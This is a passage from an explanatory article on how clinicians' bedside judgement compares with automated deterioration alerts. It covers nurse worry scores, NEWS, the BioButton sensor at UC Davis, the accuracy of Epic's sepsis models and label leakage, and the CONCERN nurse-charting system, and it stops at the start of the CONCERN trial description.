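# Alert Fatigue, Automation Bias and Loss of Observation Skills Among Clinicians Who Use AI Warnings and Staffing Algorithms

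## What clinicians notice at the bedside, and what the software can see

Some hospital patients deteriorate after admission, meaning that they decline, sometimes quickly, towards intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. One common cause is sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that kills many hospital patients and that doctors treat most successfully when they start early. Much therefore depends on who notices the decline and how soon. Noticing it used to be the job of bedside nurses and doctors alone, but hospitals now give part of that job to software.

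On a typical ward, a nurse washes patients, brings their medicines, and measures their pulse, breathing and blood pressure every six to eight hours. During this work, the nurse sees how each patient looks, talks and moves. A computer combines the measurements with other data in the electronic record. When the result crosses a threshold, an alert that the patient may need attention appears on a screen or phone. Software may also determine how many patients the nurse cares for, because many hospitals use staffing algorithms, which forecast nursing workload and recommend or set how many nurses work where. Both programs affect how much time and attention the nurse has for observing patients.

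Many alerts start from an early warning score, which estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from vital signs and sometimes other data. The best known is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) of the Royal College of Physicians in Britain, which runs from 0 to 20. Each vital sign scores points according to how far it is from normal, and the total determines how often the nurse must check the patient and whom to call. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* (van Rossum, Bekhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives a scoring table used on Dutch surgical wards. In that table, a heart rate of 130 or more beats a minute scores three points and 101 to 110 scores one, but anything from 51 to 100 scores zero, so a patient whose pulse climbs from 60 to 98 overnight gains no points for the change.

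An alert's sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and its positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Raising one usually lowers the other. For example, software that flagged everyone on the ward would have perfect sensitivity, but almost all of its alerts would be false.

### The signs behind a nurse's worry

Nurses often report that they knew a patient was getting worse before the vital signs changed. Researchers use the term "nurse worry" for a nurse's judgement that a patient is getting worse, whether or not the vital signs show it. Many hospitals accept worry as enough reason to call a rapid response team, a small group with critical-care experience that comes to the ward. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) cites one hospital where worry alone prompted nearly a quarter of these calls.

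Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed what nurses' worry consists of in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*. They searched 4,006 records and kept 18 studies from general adult wards. Some were interviews in which nurses recalled patients who had deteriorated, and others were analyses of rapid response calls that nurses had made out of worry. The reviewers extracted 170 descriptions, merged the synonyms into 37 signs and sorted these into ten indicators. The table below lists the indicators and how many studies reported each. The last column compares them with the vital signs that early warning scores commonly use.

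| Indicator | What nurses describe | Studies (of 18) | Vital sign that may capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Noisy breathing, no full sentences | 9 | Respiratory rate, oxygen saturation |
| Circulation | Pale, clammy or cold skin | 9 | Heart rate, blood pressure |
| Temperature | Shaking chills, fever | 3 | Temperature |
| Mentation | Lethargy, confusion, fewer words | 9 | Level of consciousness |
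| Agitation | Restlessness, pulling at tubes | 10 | None |
| Pain | New or increasing pain | 8 | Pain score, in some systems |
| Unexpected trajectory | Not eating, not recovering as expected | 7 | None |
| Patient feels unwell | A feeling of impending doom | 2 | None |
| Nurse's own observation | Changed behaviour, a look in the eyes | 11 | None |
| Knowing without a rationale | Gut feeling | 11 | None |

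The two indicators that appeared most often, in 11 studies each, have no corresponding vital sign. Even the indicators in the upper rows correspond only loosely to theirs. A respiratory rate does not show that the patient has stopped finishing sentences, and a nurse may worry about a rate that is only a little higher than yesterday's, or about skin that is "just a bit paler". A scoring table applies the same cut-offs to everyone, but these changes are relative to the particular patient, so Byrne and colleagues treat "knowing the patient" as the baseline from which a nurse works.

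Seven of the 18 studies found that nurses worried before the vital signs worsened. This evidence is only suggestive, because nearly all the research was retrospective and a nurse who looks back on a patient who collapsed will remember feeling uneasy better than the many times that feeling came to nothing. Douw and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased their results. In their review, the patient's own complaint, the nurse's observation and the unexplained gut feeling all came up in interviews, but none of them appeared in the analyses of rapid response calls. This is probably because nurses who have to justify a call write down the breathlessness or chest pain and leave out the look in the patient's eyes.

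Software that works from the record has the same gap. Models more elaborate than NEWS use more data, but mostly of the same sort. eCART, for example, is a machine-learning model that draws on 27 vital signs and laboratory values, according to *Data vs. Intuition*, a conference abstract on combining such a score with nurses' judgement. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American for *AI enters the exam room* that the digital file leaves out things such as how patients answer questions and how they walk. But a hospital can add a field for a new observation, and some models pick up nurses' concern indirectly, from how the nurses chart.

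### How accurate the worry is

To measure how good these judgements are, someone has to write them down before the outcome is known, rather than rely on memory. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, did this on two medical and two surgical units, with 100 beds in total, at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. At the start of every shift, and again whenever their view changed, nurses gave each patient a "Worry Factor" from 0 to 4. A score of 0 or 1 meant the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating, and scores from 2 to 4 indicated increasing worry. The forms stayed out of the medical record. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts and 3,185 patients, with 169 outcome events: 86 rapid response calls, 76 transfers to intensive care and 7 resuscitation calls.

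Nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who did not know the original scores examined each case, and in 380 (77%) at least two agreed that the patient had been deteriorating and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. The Worry Factor also predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.964 using all five levels and 0.92 when they were merged into three. This area is the chance that a patient who goes on to be transferred scored higher than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

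Those figures are high, but the absolute risks are much less dramatic because transfer is rare. On an average day, 0.15% of patients went to intensive care. The risk of transfer the next day was 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a score of 4, the maximum. Worry can have a low positive predictive value for transfer and a high one for the reviewers' verdict because staff treat many deteriorating patients successfully on the ward.

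A nurse's worry also helps to bring about the events it predicts. When a score rose to 4 during a shift, the nurse called the responsible clinician in 98% of cases, and that clinician came to the bedside in 43%. A rapid response call followed within a day in 63%. Some of the transfers must have happened because a nurse raised a concern, and the study cannot separate these from transfers that would have happened anyway. The study also reports that its figure is better than those of most published early warning scores, but this comparison carries limited weight because the hospitals and patients were different.

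*Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) compared nurses' intuition with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in the same patients at a 350-bed hospital near Brussels. The scale breaks intuition down into nine items, including altered facial expression, lethargy, restlessness, a change in skin colour and a staring gaze. The nurse scores each item 0 if absent, 1 if present and 2 if very present, and a total of 5 or more counts as a flag. Monitors on the same wards calculated NEWS, also with a threshold of 5.

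Of 313 patients, 10 died, needed a resuscitation call or went to intensive care unexpectedly within 24 hours. The nurses' scale flagged 31 patients, including 9 of the 10, which gives a sensitivity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 29% (9 of 31). NEWS, which is based on vital signs, flagged 11 patients, including 3 of the 10, for a sensitivity of 30% and a positive predictive value of 27% (3 of 11). The nurses' flags were wrong about as often as those from NEWS, but they identified six more of the 10 patients.

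With ten events, two or three patients could have changed the result. The design also somewhat favoured the nurses, because they could fill in the form whenever something seemed suspicious as well as at admission, and forms prompted by suspicion will tend to score high. An earlier study by the same group, *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* (2023), found an area under the curve of 0.957 on four wards of a Belgian hospital. The advantage looks smaller outside Belgium. In *A comparative study of the predictive value of 2 instruments*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both scores on critically ill neurosurgical patients in China and found that both predicted well, with the nurses' scale only slightly ahead.

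A vital-signs score must miss patients who deteriorate with normal vital signs. This group is large enough to matter, though estimates of its size differ widely. Van Rossum and colleagues cite a study in which 41% of life-threatening events had no abnormal vital sign beforehand. Haegdorens and colleagues cite another in which one in eight patients who died or went to intensive care had normal vital signs.

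### How nurses acquire the skill, and where it fails

The standard account in nursing comes from Patricia Benner's 1982 article "From novice to expert", which describes five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. Novices follow the same rules in every situation, such as calling the doctor when the blood pressure falls below a given number. With experience, nurses begin to recognise whole situations, and experts often grasp what is wrong before working out why. Benner later defined intuition as "a judgment without a rationale", a phrase Douw and colleagues quote. The Mayo data offer limited support for this account. Reviewers confirmed 68% of the deteriorations reported by nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those reported by more experienced nurses.

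Benner describes how expertise develops but gives no way to tell a sound intuition from a confident mistake. Psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust intuitive judgement, and lecture slides from UC Irvine set out the classic evidence on each side. Paul Meehl's 1954 review found that simple statistical formulas predicted better than human judges in almost every comparison. Inconsistency is a major weakness of intuitive judgement. But Crandall and Getchell-Reiter reported in 1993 that nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could identify infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests turned positive.

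In 2009, Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists from opposing camps, examined their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. Collins, in *Expertise*, illustrates the first condition by contrasting chess, where the position on the board is a dependable guide, with the stock market, where public information is little help in predicting tomorrow's price. People's confidence in a judgment is not a reliable sign that they are right.

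Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that ward nurses meet both conditions because they watch many patients for long stretches and soon learn what becomes of them. This is plausible for common problems such as sepsis or respiratory failure, but less so for a complication that a nurse sees once in several years. Feedback is also uneven, since a nurse who calls for help usually gets an answer within the hour, while one who noticed nothing may be off shift by the time the patient collapses and may never hear of it. If this account is right, the skill should weaken when nurses spend fewer hours at the bedside or have fewer occasions to form a judgement and see it tested. This is the mechanism behind the fear that clinicians will lose skills they hand over to software.

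Even experienced nurses differ in how they score the same patient. In 611 patient-shifts at the Mayo Clinic, the charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift, scored the patient independently of the bedside nurse. The two gave the identical score 70% of the time and agreed in 93% of cases on whether the patient was deteriorating. If the double-scored patients were typical, two nurses would have agreed on deterioration about that often by chance, because about 98% of all scores at the start of a shift were 0 or 1.

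Turning the feeling into a checklist does not remove the problem. In *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, a commentary named after the article it criticises, Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024) object that the Belgian scale offers no standard for telling "present" from "very present". They add that changes in skin colour are harder to see on dark skin, and that confused or unconscious patients cannot report how they feel. They advise using the scale together with NEWS, and Haegdorens and colleagues likewise warn nurses not to stop taking vital signs.

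Clinicians also have to pass their concerns on to someone who can act on them. Byrne and colleagues describe research in which many nurses did not call the rapid response team even though they were concerned and knew that the patient met the criteria. A machine-generated score can help, since nurses say it gives their concerns credibility with doctors.

### The BioButton at UC Davis Health

Nurses measure vital signs too seldom, and wearable sensors could solve that part of the problem. On the Dutch surgical wards, van Rossum and colleagues fitted patients with wireless sensors that took readings every minute, kept the readings from the staff, and worked out afterwards what alerts an hourly score would have produced. At a threshold of 3, the sensors would have flagged 12 of 15 complications in the 24 hours before treatment began. Scores from the nurses' measurements caught 40% at best, partly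 because nurses had recorded the respiratory rate in only about half of their checks. The sensors would also have produced two alerts per patient per day, 85% of them false. The nurses had expressed worry more often about the patients who developed complications than about the others.

More frequent measurement helps, however, only if the condition changes what the sensor measures. UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, ran into this difficulty in 2023, when it introduced the BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit and called the device "transformational". The BioButton is a small sensor that sticks to the patient's chest and continuously tracks vital signs such as heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse with 17 years at the hospital, told Scientific American that the alerts didn't specify how vital signs had changed, and that she often followed them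 up and found nothing. She also had what she called her own internal alerts about patients she wanted to keep an eye on. She said that before the launch, she and her colleagues had asked managers how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to an alert, but got few clear answers.

The managers told the nurses that the BioButton could help detect haemorrhagic strokes early, and that patients on that unit were at particular risk of them. In a haemorrhagic stroke, a blood vessel bleeds in or around the brain. The functions of the damaged area usually suffer first, so the patient becomes hard to rouse, slurs words or loses balance. The brainstem, which regulates heartbeat and breathing, is often affected only later, once the bleeding has raised the pressure inside the skull enough to squeeze it. By the time pulse and breathing change, Beebe said, "You'd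 be kind of dying at that point." The BioButton measured none of the earlier signs. A nurse can check for all of them except loss of balance by waking the patient and having a short conversation.

UC Davis Health stopped using the device after about a year. Beebe says nurses were catching the really sick patients much faster than the sensor did. The hospital says only that it ran the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and decided against adopting it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. Neither explanation includes figures, and Beebe also represents the nurses' union, which had asked for formal talks before the rollout. But her objection about strokes follows from what the sensor measured, regardless of whose account is right, and the hospital could have checked that before the first patient wore one.

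## How a deterioration alert is computed, and why many are false alarms

The BioButton could give little early warning of a stroke because it measured the wrong signs. Most deterioration alerts draw on the electronic record, which holds far more about each patient, but many of these alerts are also false. The best-studied examples are the sepsis models of Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. Hundreds of American hospitals use these models, and independent researchers have tested them repeatedly.

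### From the record to the alert

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and the second in 2022. Both recalculate each patient's score every 15 minutes. The software first collects the latest entries from the patient's record. For the second version, these include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' charted assessments, medicines and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

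The software then combines the inputs into one number. The first version used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. The second uses many decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the heart rate is above a certain value. Each tree's result moves the score slightly up or down. Training adds the trees one at a time, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. Because the result of one test determines which test comes next, the same heart rate can count for more in one patient than in another, which is impossible in a simple points table like that of NEWS. The final score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

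The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. Aquino, writing in CAP Today, describes a hospital where a score of 6% or more in the emergency department, or 8% on a ward, triggers a pop-up. If the symptoms fit sepsis, the clinician has to open a set of standard orders. Otherwise the clinician can record that the symptoms do not fit, that the patient needs further assessment, or that treatment is already under way.

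Each hospital chooses its own threshold, and so decides how many false alarms to accept for each patient it catches. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, evaluated Epic's Deterioration Index, a similar score that predicts death on the ward or unplanned transfer to intensive care. At a threshold of 41, the index had a sensitivity of 50% and a positive predictive value of 6%, or about 16 false alarms for each true one. At 54, there were about six false alarms for each true one, but sensitivity fell to 24%. The higher threshold would spare staff most of the false alarms but miss about half of the deteriorations that the lower one catches.

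### The arithmetic of a rare condition

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The score reached the threshold of 6 in 6,971 hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

The model therefore flagged 2,552 − 1,709 = 843 cases of sepsis, which is a sensitivity of 33%. The other 6,128 flags were false. The positive predictive value was 843 ÷ 6,971, or about 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

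All but 183 of those 843 patients received timely antibiotics, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. That is one patient without timely antibiotics for every 38 flags. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed. The other 680 or so were neither flagged nor given timely antibiotics.

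False flags outnumbered true ones mainly because patients without sepsis greatly outnumber patients with it. The model's specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged, was 83%. It wrongly flagged only 17% of the hospitalizations without sepsis, but there were 35,903 of those, and 17% of them is more than twice the number of all the sepsis cases. The general formula, in which prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, is:

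Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table below keeps the sensitivity and specificity from Michigan and changes only the prevalence. Each row is for 10,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Patients with sepsis | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (Michigan) | 664 | 219 | 1,594 | 12% |
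| 2% | 200 | 66 | 1,673 | 4% |
| 0.34% | 34 | 11 | 1,701 | 0.7% |

At a prevalence of 2%, the same software would produce about 26 flags for each case of sepsis. The model is the same in each row, so a hospital cannot assume that a positive predictive value measured elsewhere will hold for its own patients.

The lowest prevalence in the table comes from two paediatric emergency departments. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers 331,061 visits after a vendor's sepsis alert went live, including 1,114 cases of sepsis. At this prevalence, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, much better than the one at Michigan, would have a positive predictive value of only about 6%. The vendor's model also predicted sepsis less well in use than the vendor had reported.

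An alert with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. When the paediatric alert appeared, the nurse called colleagues together to assess the child. After the alert was introduced, children with sepsis received their first rapid dose of fluid about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though chance could explain the difference in antibiotic timing. The study compared two periods, so other changes in the departments may have contributed.

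### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

Epic rejected the Michigan findings. In a statement that Jercich quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It also cited the 183 patients as evidence for the model, saying clinicians might otherwise have missed them.

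The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed more than the 67% of cases that 6 missed. When a later study found that the alerts came late, Epic made the opposite complaint, that the threshold was too high. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* quotes a spokesperson who said that a threshold several points higher than most customers use would make alerts less timely. Both replies are correct, but neither explains the main discrepancy, which is that Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 and the Michigan researchers found 0.63. This measure covers all thresholds, so the choice of 6 cannot have lowered it.

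Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. No single test can show whether a patient has sepsis, so anyone who trains or tests a model must decide which patients count as cases and when their sepsis began. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh told Malcom, for *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that hospitals bill differently, and that Epic had in effect built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition.

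Epic has since adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition published in 2016. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. This reasonably explains the original choice, since the training data came from 2013 to 2015, but it does not show that the old definition was good enough for hospitals to rely on several years later.

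Newer definitions of sepsis still differ. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of the model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and scored its predictions against three definitions. All three require signs of organ dysfunction. Sepsis-3 also requires evidence that clinicians suspected infection, shown by their ordering cultures and giving antibiotics. Medicare's measure also requires abnormal vital signs or blood counts, and the CDC's requires a longer course of antibiotics.

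| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Area under the curve | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11% |
| Medicare (SEP-1) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 7% |
| CDC (Adult Sepsis Event) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 6% |

The model ranked patients most accurately under Medicare's definition of sepsis, but a smaller share of its flags were correct than under Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many patients met Medicare's criteria. The positive predictive values apply to thresholds that balance missed cases against false flags. For Sepsis-3, that threshold was 9, at which the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, or about 42,000 in under six months.

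### How the second version performs

The 2021 Michigan result describes a model that Epic has since replaced, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it in August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version in live use at four American health systems, covering 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. At each system they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases and calculated how often flags at that threshold were correct.

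| Health system | Prevalence | Area under the curve | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The researchers also calculated the first version's scores in the background, and the second version did better at every site. At the same sensitivity, the first version's positive predictive value was between 7% and 14%. At Michigan, the second version flagged 17% of patients without sepsis, the same share as the first version did in the 2021 study, but it caught 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the later study included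 emergency patients who went home.

Even with the improvement, there are still four to eight flagged patients for each case of sepsis, and this counts each patient's stay only once. Staff may receive several alerts about one patient, and an alert that comes days before sepsis begins is little help. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

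Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap in 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals around Boston. At a threshold of 25, which Epic suggests for a first evaluation, the positive predictive value was 14.5% per hospitalization. When they checked the score every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the positive predictive value was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

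Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, reported in a preprint, muting for eight hours lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. A false alarm soon after admission could silence a later, correct alert. The simulation used the standard model without adjusting it to the hospitals' own patients, so a tuned version might do better.

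### Why performance varies between hospitals

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 external studies of Epic's prediction models, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for each model with more than one study. The first sepsis model had an average area under the curve of 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. The Deterioration Index averaged 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported. But these averages don't reliably show how well a model works at a particular hospital. In one study of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's area under the curve ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

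According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and that hospitals can now train the sepsis model on their own patients. This is a reasonable answer to the 0.65 figure, but local training does not remove the variation between health systems. All four systems in the 2026 validation had trained the second version locally, and the threshold for 60% sensitivity still ranged from 14 to 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

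Much of the variation in accuracy comes from differences between patients. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Someone with cancer or failing kidneys may have abnormal blood results every day, so the onset of sepsis stands out less. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one health system, where the second version's area under the curve for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The software is weaker on the wards, where nurses check vital signs only every few hours, than in the emergency department, where a doctor will usually examine the patient soon anyway.

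Working habits matter too, since the software can only use what staff have measured and entered. In the first hour after arrival, the second version's scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, and some hospitals obtain one faster than others. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis during this period. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Including them lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

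A model can perform similarly at different sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University, at four sites in a community health system and found areas under the curve between 0.906 and 0.960. But those sites may have been more alike than Michigan and MetroHealth are, and a model with a high area under the curve can still produce frequent false alarms.

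Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently on their own patients before any clinician receives an alert. The hospital can then count how many alerts each threshold would produce and how many cases it would miss. Mass General Brigham and the Boston hospitals tested the second version this way.

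## Why prediction models depend on clinicians' own suspicion

A silent test, in which the software runs in the background, can make a model look more useful than it is. Doctors and nurses still examine patients, order tests and start treatment, and they enter all of this in the electronic record the software uses to compute its score. Some of the score's accuracy may therefore come from what clinicians have already worked out.

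Suppose a nurse finds that a patient has become confused and tells the doctor. The doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen, and blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. The orders appear in the record before any results are back. If patients with such orders often had sepsis in the model's training data, the score rises at the next calculation and crosses the threshold. The doctor then receives an alert for the sepsis they already suspected.

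A model can come to depend on clinicians' suspicion without anyone intending it. Training gives weight to whatever accompanied sepsis in past records, including orders for blood cultures, which clinicians place when they suspect sepsis and are fairly good at suspecting it. Researchers call this label leakage because the model's input data contain part of the answer it is supposed to predict. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was especially prone to this because antibiotics were both an input and one of the signs Epic had used to date the onset of sepsis.

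### Accuracy before the first order

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how well the first version predicted sepsis before clinicians had acted. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. For each patient with sepsis, they noted when a clinician first ordered blood cultures, a lactate test, antibiotics or intravenous fluids. In 85% of these cases, the first order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

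They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, with an earlier cut-off time for each, and discarded the scores after it. A patient counted as flagged if their highest remaining score was 6 or more.

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
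| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row matters little in practice because it includes scores from after the sepsis was evident. The middle row is the usual test, and its result is close to the 0.63 that Wong, Otles and colleagues found at the same hospital. In the bottom row, the model does no better than guessing and misses four of every five patients who go on to develop sepsis.

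Label leakage is only part of the explanation. Before the first order, the record also holds less information of every kind. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders by then, compared with 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If having less data hurt the Epic model by the same amount, that would account for 0.09 of its 0.15 drop, and its reliance on orders would account for the remaining 0.06.

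The method may also have understated both models' performance. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while the typical stay without sepsis lasted more than three days. A patient scored for only a few hours has fewer chances to reach a high score, which may be why the last figure is below 0.5.

None of these explanations makes the alert more useful to a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis. But the result comes from one hospital and the first version of the model. The second version also uses medicines and procedures, so it could have the same weakness. A hospital could check for this by testing the model without showing clinicians its alerts and applying the same cut-offs.

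Formal criteria are a late point from which to measure an early warning. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a vignette than on a busy ward, but even if the gap were half as long, a model could warn of sepsis before the patient met the definition and still be later than the doctor.

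### How CONCERN uses nurses' charting

The usefulness of an alert based on a clinician's suspicion depends on who receives it. A doctor who has just ordered blood cultures learns nothing from an alert based on that order, but a doctor on another floor may not know that a nurse has started checking a patient every hour. A team led by Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, developed a system for the second situation. CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) is designed to detect nurses' worry from the way they chart and show it to everyone who cares for the patient.

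Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, explain the reasoning. Hospitals require nurses to record certain things at certain times. A nurse who records more than that has probably seen something worth checking. The software therefore counts entries and largely ignores the values in them, so a heart rate of 70 and a heart rate of 130 each count as one measurement. The 2021 version used these patterns from the previous 12 hours:

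- how often nurses recorded each of five vital signs, and whether they took all five together or only one
- how often they added a comment to a vital sign
- whether they gave a medicine prescribed for use as needed, or withheld a scheduled one
- how often they wrote a note, and whether it mentioned any of 21 topics, such as chest pain, an abnormal mental state or general concern

The software counted each of these, except the topics of the notes, separately for common and uncommon times of day. A blood pressure reading at an hour when nurses seldom take one suggests that somebody decided to take it.

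Oxygen saturation values can mislead on their own. A nurse who keeps turning up a patient's oxygen can keep the saturation normal while the patient's lungs get worse. Nurses told the researchers that they write a comment next to the reading to alert the doctor to this. A doctor can easily overlook the comment in a long record, but the software counts it.

The model combines the counts into a risk of deterioration and displays it as a coloured icon beside the patient's name, updated every hour. Green means low risk, yellow means increased risk without active signs of deterioration, and red means the patient is showing such signs. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, set the cut-offs so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow, to avoid overwhelming staff. Clicking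 the icon opens a list of the factors behind the score and a chart of the score over 72 hours.

The developers claim that CONCERN identifies deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. The figure reflects the fact that a red CONCERN score distinguished patients who would have an event 48 hours later about as well as a high NEWS distinguished those who would have one 6 hours later. It does not mean that staff learn about a given patient 42 hours sooner.

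There is better evidence that how often nurses chart adds predictive information to vital signs. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 63,285 intensive care admissions in the United States, using data from 36 to 12 hours before the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went home. Nurses had recorded the heart rate 38 times on average for patients who deteriorated and 25 times for the others. The positive predictive value was 12% for a score based on vital signs, 19% for a model based only on how often nurses charted, and 26% for a model using both. Each detected only about a quarter of the deteriorations.

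Two of CONCERN's developers, Rossetti and Kenrick Cato, co-wrote that study, but its method, a count of entries, is cruder than CONCERN's. A count also doesn't show whether a nurse is worried or following a doctor's order for hourly checks. A model built on nurses' attention will miss patients who receive less of it. Rossetti (2026) reports in *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* that nurses wrote slightly fewer comments about patients whose main language was not English, although they measured these patients' vital signs about as often as other patients'.

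### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti's team tested the system in a cluster-randomized trial, which assigned whole hospital units to either the score or usual care. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reported the results as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025. The trial covered 74 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States, with 37 units in each group. It ran for a year in each of two health systems between October 2020 and October 2022. It excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders. The hospitals' rules for calling for help were the same in both groups.

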